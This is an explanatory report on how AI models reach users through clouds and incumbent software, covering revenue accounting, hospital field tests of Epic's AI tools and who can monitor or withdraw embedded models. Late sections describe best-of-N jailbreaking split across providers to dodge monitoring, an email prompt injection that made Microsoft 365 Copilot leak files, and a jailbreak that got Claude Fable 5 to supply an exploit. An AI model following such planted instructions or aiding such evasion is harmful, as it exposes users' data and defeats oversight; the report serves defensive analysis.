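The 48% reflects who sold access to Claude, not how much of its use takes place inside incumbent software. A start-up might buy Claude through Amazon and build a coding tool that competes with an established one. An established software company might buy directly from Anthropic and put Claude into a product with millions of users, and its payments would then fall outside the 48%. Subscriptions, which come closest to direct use by individuals and teams, supplied $789 million in 2025, about 17% of revenue, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症*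 (2026). Payment by usage supplied almost all the rest.

The cloud figure does show that companies are drawn to buy through suppliers they already have contracts with. For a company that already rents computers from Amazon, adding Claude there takes less work than signing with a new supplier. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies' sales networks give it a reach that a single organisation would struggle to build.

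Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for distribution in 2025, according to the prospectus, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through them. At the end of that year customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Both companies sell competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic warns that this knowledge could affect how they allocate computing power and which products they promote.

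### Gross and net accounting

When a developer sells through a partner, it can record either the customer's full payment (gross revenue) or only what it receives after the partner's cut (net revenue). Which one applies depends on the developer's role in the sale, including whether it controls the relationship with the customer and whether it is responsible for delivering the product.

Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI directly and $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20. With gross accounting, the developer's revenue is $200, half of it through the cloud, and the $20 is listed as an expense. With net accounting, its revenue is $180, of which $80, or 44%, comes through the cloud. The developer has $180 left in both cases, but its reported revenue and the cloud's share of it are higher with gross accounting.

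Anthropic reports revenue before deducting fees. Deducting the $351 million in fees for 2025 would lower its revenue from $4.6 billion to about $4.2 billion, and the share from sales through the clouds from 47% to about 43%. The difference is modest because the fees are low.

How partner sales are counted makes a much larger difference for OpenAI, which records only its own share of some of them. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was $70 billion. The actual figure was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The higher figure included partner sales in full because it came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules, though OpenAI has complained to investors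 and staff that Anthropic's method makes Anthropic's revenue look billions of dollars larger.

If partners keep the whole $20 billion gap, their cut must be much bigger than that of Anthropic's partners. It would be 29% even if all $70 billion came through partners, and it must be higher than that because OpenAI also sells a great deal directly. Suppose, for example, that customers pay partners $25 billion a year for OpenAI's models and OpenAI receives $5 billion of it. Partners then account for 36% of OpenAI's sales on the gross method and 10% on the net one. The same sales could therefore be used to argue for or against the claim that platforms are a main channel for OpenAI's models, depending on the method.

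Neither method captures everything platforms earn from a model. If an employer pays Microsoft $30 for a Copilot seat and Microsoft spends $6 to run models from several developers, those developers together will record at most $6 in revenue. Developers' revenue therefore tends to understate the platforms' role.

A developer's revenue is also a poor guide to how many people it reaches. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualised $50 billion comes to about $12.5 billion a quarter. If Anthropic's cloud share and fees stayed at their earlier levels, its net revenue was still close to $16 billion, more than OpenAI's. Most of that came from customers who pay by usage, and a company running agents all day pays far more than a person asking occasional questions.

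### Two ways to read the figures

One reading of these figures is that platforms can offer AI to a huge number of people but have trouble getting them to use it. Microsoft could offer Copilot to hundreds of millions of office workers who already had its software, but after more than two years employers had paid for it on only a few percent of seats. OpenAI had no office suite or phone operating system of its own and still passed a billion weekly users. ChatGPT should have struggled more if being the default were decisive.

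On the other reading, direct apps lead now, but platforms will catch up as work shifts to agents. A person can paste an email into ChatGPT, but an agent that handles a week of correspondence needs standing access to the mailbox, calendar and company files. The platform already has that access and can decide how much to give others, unless courts or regulators restrict that choice. Hospitals' use of generative AI inside record software nearly doubled in a year, which gives this view some support.

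Microsoft's strategy assumes the second reading. In July its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented its products as the best place to use any developer's model and described models as "an input" (Millward, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, 2026). Microsoft has an interest in arguing this, but the growth in credit use suggests that more of its customers are now paying for work that agents actually do.

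The evidence on how models are distributed now is stronger than the evidence for the forecast that customers will move to incumbents. ChatGPT gained users faster in the autumn of 2026 than earlier in the year, and the clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue had levelled off by June. We would not expect this if customers were steadily moving to incumbents, but both figures are weak tests, because ChatGPT's new users may never use office software and cloud sales include many independent products.

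Direct apps are also starting to work inside the platforms. ChatGPT can now read records from Epic, and a doctor who opens it inside a patient's chart could count as a weekly user for OpenAI and an active user for Epic. As these connections spread, user counts will become less useful for comparing the two channels.

Microsoft could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how many paid Copilot seats are active each week, both overall and at companies that also pay for ChatGPT. If the active share at those companies rises as agents take on longer tasks, access to data is probably as valuable as assumed in the second reading. If it stays low while ChatGPT use grows, workers are choosing ChatGPT despite the extra effort.

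## Field tests of models built into existing software

To find out whether an AI tool works well, researchers have to test it where people use it, because user counts and revenue don't show this. The longest series of such tests is of Epic's sepsis model, which is not a frontier model. Hundreds of hospitals had switched it on before outside researchers showed how often it failed.

### Epic's sepsis model

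Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment improves survival, but doctors often can't diagnose it with certainty as it develops. Epic built its first sepsis model, a fairly simple statistical formula, from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold.

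*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's discrimination, the probability that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, was 63%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and random guessing would give 50%.

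At the threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model* gives the number as 109 if they also responded to repeat alerts. This is probably why Wachter writes of more than 100 false alarms for every real case.

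Doctors gave timely treatment to many of the patients the model missed. A sepsis model is therefore most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, this model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Most of the gap between 63% and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

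According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it can't improve the 63%, which already accounts for every possible threshold.

Jenna Wiens, corresponding author on a later Michigan study, suspected that some of the model's data reflect what clinicians already suspect, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis, so a model that relies on such orders can look accurate while adding nothing to what the doctor knows.

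Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had just introduced it. Discrimination ranged from 82% to 92%, close to the 83% to 86% that Epic had reported, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version at the same sites. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores recorded before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

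False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting without local testing could miss far more cases than expected.

The new version also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

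Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts tested the second version on 198,494 patient encounters before any clinician saw its scores, so its alerts couldn't influence what doctors did. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports discrimination of 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

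The result also depended on which patients they included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and many of those patients were presumably easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, discrimination fell from 89% to 75% under the definition the hospital used to train the model. Similarly, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found 86% for whole hospital stays but 62% for individual predictions, which are what a nurse sees during a shift.

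Many hospitals kept the first version anyway. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. An embedded tool can stay in use long after better evidence and a better version exist, because each hospital has to make the change itself.

### Drafted replies to patients

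Researchers exposed the first sepsis model's weakness by checking its predictions against what happened to patients. Draft replies can't be checked in the same way, so the early studies of Epic's drafts measured whether clinicians used them and whether they saved time.

At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician used it for 20% of replies. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists in primary care. The time clinicians spent on each reply didn't change significantly.

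The clinicians still reported less strain, with their average score on a 100-point scale of task load falling from 61 to 47. But only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group, so the improvement could partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or who chose to answer.

UC San Diego's study of 122 physicians, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, linked the drafts to longer reading times and longer replies, but found no change in the time physicians took to reply. Physicians valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. Patients may well benefit from fuller, kinder replies, even if the drafts save physicians no time.

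More recent work has found some time savings. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed system logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 health professionals in New York. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that poor drafts caused some of the early reluctance. NYU Stern reports that response times improved by 7% in a study of more than 55,000 messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message, but says that reviewing the drafts may offset it.

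The offset could be large, because the software drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of the messages got no reply. For each message that a clinician answered, four others had drafts that nobody needed. If the clinician spent five seconds glancing at each of those four drafts, that would cancel the 20 seconds saved. A feature that first predicted whether a message needed a reply might save more time than one that wrote better drafts.

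The results also depend on what counts as using a draft. At a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, clinicians chose the draft for 58% of replies, almost three times the rate at Stanford. But *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that they kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 43% of those cases. By that stricter measure, they used the draft in about a quarter of all replies, much closer to the American figures.

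Evidence from real clinics is still limited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most using simulated or anonymised messages. The live pilots, mainly in Epic, found low use, inconsistent time savings and an almost universal need for editing.

### Errors that clinicians let through

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct AI-drafted replies before they reach patients. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2025 by giving primary care physicians drafts with errors, addressed to fictitious patients. epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. On average they missed two-thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and all but one physician sent at least one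 reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Yet 75% of the participants thought the drafts were safe.

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 replies that began as AI drafts, and 1% of the drafts contained a serious error. If clinicians missed two-thirds of those errors, about 67 patients would receive one. In practice, clinicians might miss fewer, since they may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting. They might also miss more, because participants in an experiment know that someone will check their work, while a doctor who has seen hundreds of good drafts may stop looking for mistakes.

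The low rate of use therefore has a benefit, because a clinician who ignores the draft and writes a reply can't pass on its errors. If better drafts lead clinicians to use them more often, each draft may contain fewer errors, but clinicians may also become less likely to notice them. None of the studies of live use measured how many errors reached patients.

### Trials of note-taking

The evidence for AI scribes is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned doctors to use them. Lukac and colleagues divided 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties among Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, and usual care. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that DAX reduced the physicians' task load by 39.9 points and Nabla by 31.7. The size of the benefit is uncertain, as *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*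 gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 71.9 points for DAX.

Time savings appear modest. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial at an academic centre in which time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%, though physicians had to correct clinically significant errors in the notes. Another trial it covers found less exhaustion, and a third, in which physicians tried two AI scribes in turn, found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

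*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a study at several sites in which physicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. But when *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* pooled the available studies, the estimate was consistent with either a decrease or an increase in documentation time.

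Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians at six US health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The scribes may have caused some of that drop, since the randomised trials found effects in the same direction. But a month is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts, especially if a hospital uses the saved time to book more patients.

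Most of this research concerns Abridge and DAX, so it shows little about Epic's own scribe. Some early evidence comes from a short report by OLVG, the Amsterdam hospital that was the first in mainland Europe to adopt Epic's scribe. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) report that documentation time in their cardiology clinic fell by about 30% per outpatient visit in a first evaluation. They don't say how many doctors or visits this covers, and they had no comparison group. They also note that doctors have to wait for the note and check it, which lengthens the gap between patients.

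The main advantage Meijer and de Jong describe is that Epic's scribe can read the patient's chart. If a patient mentions only a "diuretic", the scribe can find the prescription for 20 mg of furosemide once a day, while a recorder that captures only the conversation cannot. An outside scribe could do the same if it had access to the chart through an API, so the advantage may come from how much data Epic shares rather than from who made the scribe.

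The scribe also made mistakes that no human would. It turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. These errors are easy to spot. A more dangerous one read like an ordinary sentence in a medical record. After a patient described their cancer treatment, the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note. Meijer and de Jong were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with AI.

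### A hospital's own assistant inside Epic

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant that clinicians open inside Epic. It runs on Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, on the hospital's own $400,000 server. The assistant reads the patient's record through Epic's interface for outside apps. It can also search medical literature and documents from other Brussels hospitals, and it lists its sources so clinicians can check them.

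*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a hospital's test of a large language model built into its electronic health records. Twenty-eight senior physicians tried it first, for a month. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, and 55% of these people used it at least once a week. They mostly asked it to find information (37% of conversations), summarise records (27%) or help write notes (21%). Only 11% of conversations were about clinical decisions.

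These numbers suggest that clinicians will keep using a tool that opens beside the chart, even if neither the record vendor nor a leading American developer made it. Griot and colleagues did not try to measure whether the tool saved time or improved care. People tend to return to a convenient tool even if it makes mistakes, so use alone is weak evidence of quality.

The assistant prompts clinicians to rate its answers. In the pilot, they rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). In the five months after the hospital-wide launch, they left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers. A nurse in the middle of a shift has little reason to stop and fill in a form, unlike a pilot volunteer who has agreed to help with an experiment.

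With so few ratings, a hospital could miss a serious problem. Clinicians sent the assistant about 20,000 messages over the five months, so if 1% of its answers had contained a serious error, there would have been about 200 such answers. If clinicians rated those answers no more often than others, the hospital would have heard about only one or two. Clinicians would probably report obvious mistakes more often, but hospitals worry most about errors that look correct.

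The ratings can also mislead. One physician in the pilot gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Another gave a thumbs-down for a "hallucination" because the assistant had mentioned palliative care, which was not in the notes even though the team was considering it. Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals also review random samples of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

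### Separating the product from the model

When an embedded tool performs badly, the cause may be the model, its instructions, the data the software sends it or how the software displays the answer. Most field tests measure the combined effect of all four.

A study at Mayo Clinic came closer to separating them. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated three drafted replies to each of 51 patient messages without being told which system had written each draft. One reply came from Epic's feature. The other two came from systems the hospital ran itself, one with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

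| Source of the draft | Quality (1–5, higher is better) | Editing effort (1–4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's feature | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The hospital's systems scored almost the same with GPT-4.1 as with Gemini, and both beat Epic's feature by more than a point. This suggests that the software around the model mattered more than which of the two models it used. In the hospital's systems, another model first searched the whole Epic record and a specialist radiation database for relevant facts. Epic's feature used standard prompts and a selection of data from the chart. Its drafts also became less complete as messages got harder, while the hospital's barely did, as we would expect if Epic's feature lacked information.

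The role of Epic's model is less clear. Emory was using GPT-5.1 in Epic by April 2026, so Mayo's Epic drafts may have come from a newer model than GPT-4.1. If so, using a better model did not compensate for having less information. The model could account for part of the gap if it was older than GPT-4.1.

The test also favoured the hospital's systems in some ways. The researchers had chosen their models and prompts in a pilot on the department's own messages. They left out simple administrative requests and kept messages that needed clinical judgement, where access to the full record helps most. Epic's feature might do much better with requests to renew a prescription. The systems differed less in correctness than in completeness and empathy, and the six clinicians agreed least about correctness. Cao and colleagues did not measure how long editing took or what happened to patients.

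Researchers at Dartmouth tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models outside any vendor's product. They compared the models' drafts with real clinicians' replies, using 146,000 messages between patients and primary care physicians. *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that editing the drafts could take longer than writing from scratch, and that the models often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Poor drafts may therefore come from the models as well as from Epic's software. But a hospital can't use these results to predict how Epic's feature would perform with those models, because Epic adds its own instructions and patient data.

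Outside hospitals, anyone can ask a platform's assistant and a developer's app the same question. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covered seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. Microsoft's Copilot got about one in four wrong, and ChatGPT one in ten.

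Claude, which Anthropic offers directly, did worse than the other two, with one answer in three wrong, so the results don't show that people generally get worse answers from a platform than from a model's developer. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, or API. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, the interface probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors, but Anthropic's objection applies to any test that uses a developer interface to judge a product people use in another form.

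The gap between Copilot and ChatGPT is also hard to interpret, because neither product's name shows which model it ran. Copilot might have used an OpenAI model too. Polling places and deadlines change, so an answer can depend more on whether the product finds a current web page than on the model. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers, and anyone who repeats the test would be testing a different product.

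A test like this is still useful to voters, who need to know whether Copilot will give them the right deadline and can't choose its parts separately. But it can't show whether a wrong answer came from the model, the search or Microsoft's instructions. To find out, a tester would have to change one at a time.

### The missing comparison

A hospital choosing between Epic's scribe and an outside one needs a test of both with the same doctors and patients, but such tests are rare. Cao and colleagues found few direct comparisons even for draft replies, which Epic has offered since 2023. Their own study compared Epic's feature with systems the hospital ran itself, not with an independent vendor's product.

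One reason is that a hospital has to pay c, the extra cost of an outside tool, before it knows whether the tool is worth it. A hospital that prefers Epic's product unless another is much better has little reason to spend that money, and one that already uses an outside scribe has little reason to set up Epic's as well.

Timing makes field testing harder. Epic's scribe has been available only since February 2026, and a good trial can easily take more than a year to plan, run and publish. The New York study of draft replies stopped collecting data in August 2024 and appeared in October 2025. Over a similar period, a hospital such as Emory may change the model and rewrite its instructions. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the model version and prompts, but only if the vendor discloses them.

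Independent vendors don't publish much useful evidence either. Wachter thinks a company that concentrates on a few tasks is likely to build better tools than a record vendor working on hundreds, but he finds it hard to get comparable performance data for start-ups' products. He writes that Epic's recent AI tools have had no failure like the sepsis model's, but there are too few published tests of those tools to be sure he is right.

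The randomised trial of DAX and Nabla shows that AI scribes can be compared directly. A hospital on Epic could randomly assign doctors to Epic's scribe, an outside scribe or no scribe. Reviewers who didn't know which tool had written a note could check it against a recording of the visit and count the errors. The hospital should also measure the time doctors spend waiting for notes and correcting them, which a log of typing time can miss.

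Such a trial could also test the advantage that Meijer and de Jong attribute to Epic. Half of the physicians with the outside scribe could use it with the same chart data that Epic's scribe receives, and the other half with only the conversation. If the outside scribe matched Epic's only when it had the chart, its performance would depend on data that Epic controls. If it fell short even with the chart, the hospital would have a reason to choose Epic's scribe for its quality as well as its convenience.

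## Who can monitor, limit or withdraw an embedded model

A field test can show how often a tool goes wrong, but once thousands of people use it every day, somebody has to notice its errors and be able to correct or remove it. A developer does nearly all of this for its own app. When its model is embedded in another company's software, contracts and software settings divide this work among the developer, the cloud host, the platform vendor and the customer.

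Anyone monitoring an embedded model has to look for two kinds of problem. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, for instance to break into a company's computers. A failure is when the model harms someone who used it properly, for instance by putting a wrong dose in a drafted reply. The cloud companies' monitoring terms mostly cover misuse.

### Who sees and controls what

The table uses Claude Fable 5 where possible because Anthropic's conditions on that model apply wherever customers use it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers risky enough to need extra safeguards, including the Fable 5 series, and states that the policies for these models "follow the model" to every platform. The Epic row relies on hospitals' published accounts because the contracts behind Epic's features are private. The columns on harm and withdrawal are partly inferred.

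| Route | Who can read flagged prompts | Who can block a user | Who sets the safeguards | Who is likely to learn of harm | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's own app | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon or the customer | Anthropic | Amazon and the customer | Anthropic or Amazon |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft or the customer | OpenAI, Microsoft and the customer | Microsoft and the customer | Microsoft |
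| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic or the customer | Anthropic | Anthropic and the customer | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, possibly Anthropic | Google or the customer | Anthropic | Google and the customer | Anthropic or Google |
| Epic's drafted replies | The hospital; others depend on contracts | The hospital | The developer, Epic and the hospital | Clinicians, then the hospital | The hospital (by switching the feature off) or Epic |

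Microsoft's cloud has opposite monitoring arrangements for two developers in the same catalogue. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promises that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample for review by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Approved customers can have storage and human review switched off, though automated checks may continue.

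Anthropic operates Claude even when it runs on Microsoft's computers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it, while classifier scores and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Some customers object to the review. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says a client, a large Dutch bank, refuses to use Anthropic's models through Foundry.

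In Microsoft's office software, Anthropic normally works as a subprocessor, handling data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU and the UK, and an administrator can change either setting. Copilot displays an indicator when Claude is in use. For preview models with data retention, however, Microsoft treats Anthropic as an independent processor under Anthropic's own terms, and the customer must enable those models separately. An office worker who picks a different model from the menu may therefore also change which company holds the text.

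Google's terms are harder to interpret. Google Cloud keeps every Fable prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and Anthropic, the model's developer, run automated checks on these logs. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic analyses the data there. A hospital's lawyers would still need to ask whether Anthropic employees can read flagged prompts.

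A cloud company also tends to know more about its customer than about the person typing. It can suspend an account, but the account may belong to a software vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals. Usually only the hospital can tell which nurse wrote a prompt. This is one reason Google Cloud advises customers to keep their own 30-day logs of Claude's use, to track misuse by their users.

### How Amazon's terms changed within months

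Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock. Before June 2026, prompts to Claude on Bedrock stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 ended this arrangement by requiring customers to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would leave its security boundary.

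AWS has since replaced that arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the setting that sent data to developers still exists but no longer sends anything. Customers who want to use Fable 5 or 5.1 must now agree to let AWS keep and review their prompts, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. If a customer has opted out of data retention, Bedrock rejects requests for these models with an error. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 don't require retention.

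The practical difference is who investigates. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It shares neither with the developer. A customer or regulator still relying on the June terms would therefore be wrong about which company could see the customer's data.

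### What a developer can't see

Privacy protections can limit monitoring because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. Suppose an attacker sends 400 variations, 100 each through Claude's own service, Foundry, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic could compare the 200 sent through the first two. AWS would hold the 100 sent through Bedrock and not pass them on. Whether Anthropic could see the 100 sent through Google Cloud would depend on how Google's terms work in practice. Anthropic's live classifiers would still check each request, but no single company could compare all 400.

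Stolen logins pose a similar problem, because a thief using a bank employee's account may send nothing that looks alarming on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting the misuse requires comparing behaviour over time and across accounts.

Customers have good reasons to refuse data retention. A prompt in a hospital can contain a patient's diagnoses and medications, and each additional company that stores it increases the risk of theft. Adding a company that handles data can also mean notifying customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and saw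 a risk to its business if competitors didn't adopt similar policies.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

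Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's software checks activity that the customer can store in its own cloud account. The alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the drawback is that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

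A large bank can do that, but an independent hospital may struggle, since these hospitals were already the least likely to test their predictive models. The arrangement is also weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the warning then goes to that customer. OpenAI's signal leaves the company some ability to act in that case. Anthropic offers these terms only to eligible customers and keeps its live classifiers running, which should reduce the danger but not remove it.

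None of this does much to help a patient who receives bad advice. Anthropic's new system looks for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and a message telling someone to double a dose contains none of these. Even a developer that kept every prompt would need to know what the chart should have said, or what happened to the patient, to recognise the mistake. Privacy terms do keep developers from studying which kinds of chart lead their models to make errors, but for failures of this sort a clinician's report is more useful than a month of logs.

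Developers' public reports on misuse reflect what they can see. OpenAI's reports mostly describe ChatGPT accounts that it found and banned. Anthropic's have also centred on accounts it could close itself, including those of criminals who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025. The published cases rarely involve a model inside someone else's software, but this is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because the prompts may be stored where the developer can't search. In early 2025 it was Microsoft that publicised a group's use of stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image models on Azure.

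### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and expose some of what it had read, without the employee clicking on anything.

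Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected. The episode supports both sides of the argument over platforms, because one company could protect every customer at once, but they had all been exposed to the same weakness until it did.

The model's developer couldn't have solved this flaw alone. A model better at ignoring stray instructions would have helped, but the danger came from a product that combined outsiders' emails, private files and a way for information to get out. A customer's administrator wouldn't have found the flaw in the usage logs without already knowing what to look for.

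One ingredient of that leak is also present when Epic's software drafts replies to patients in a hospital. The software puts the patient's message, which is text from outside, into a prompt beside data from the chart. A similar leak would be harder to cause because the chart normally belongs to the same patient and a clinician reads the draft before it is sent. An agent with access to many charts and permission to send messages unsupervised would have neither protection.

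### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for approved partners. Both were unavailable three days later. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon had called administration officials on the Thursday night to share a report on a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit.

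The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Everyone else lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

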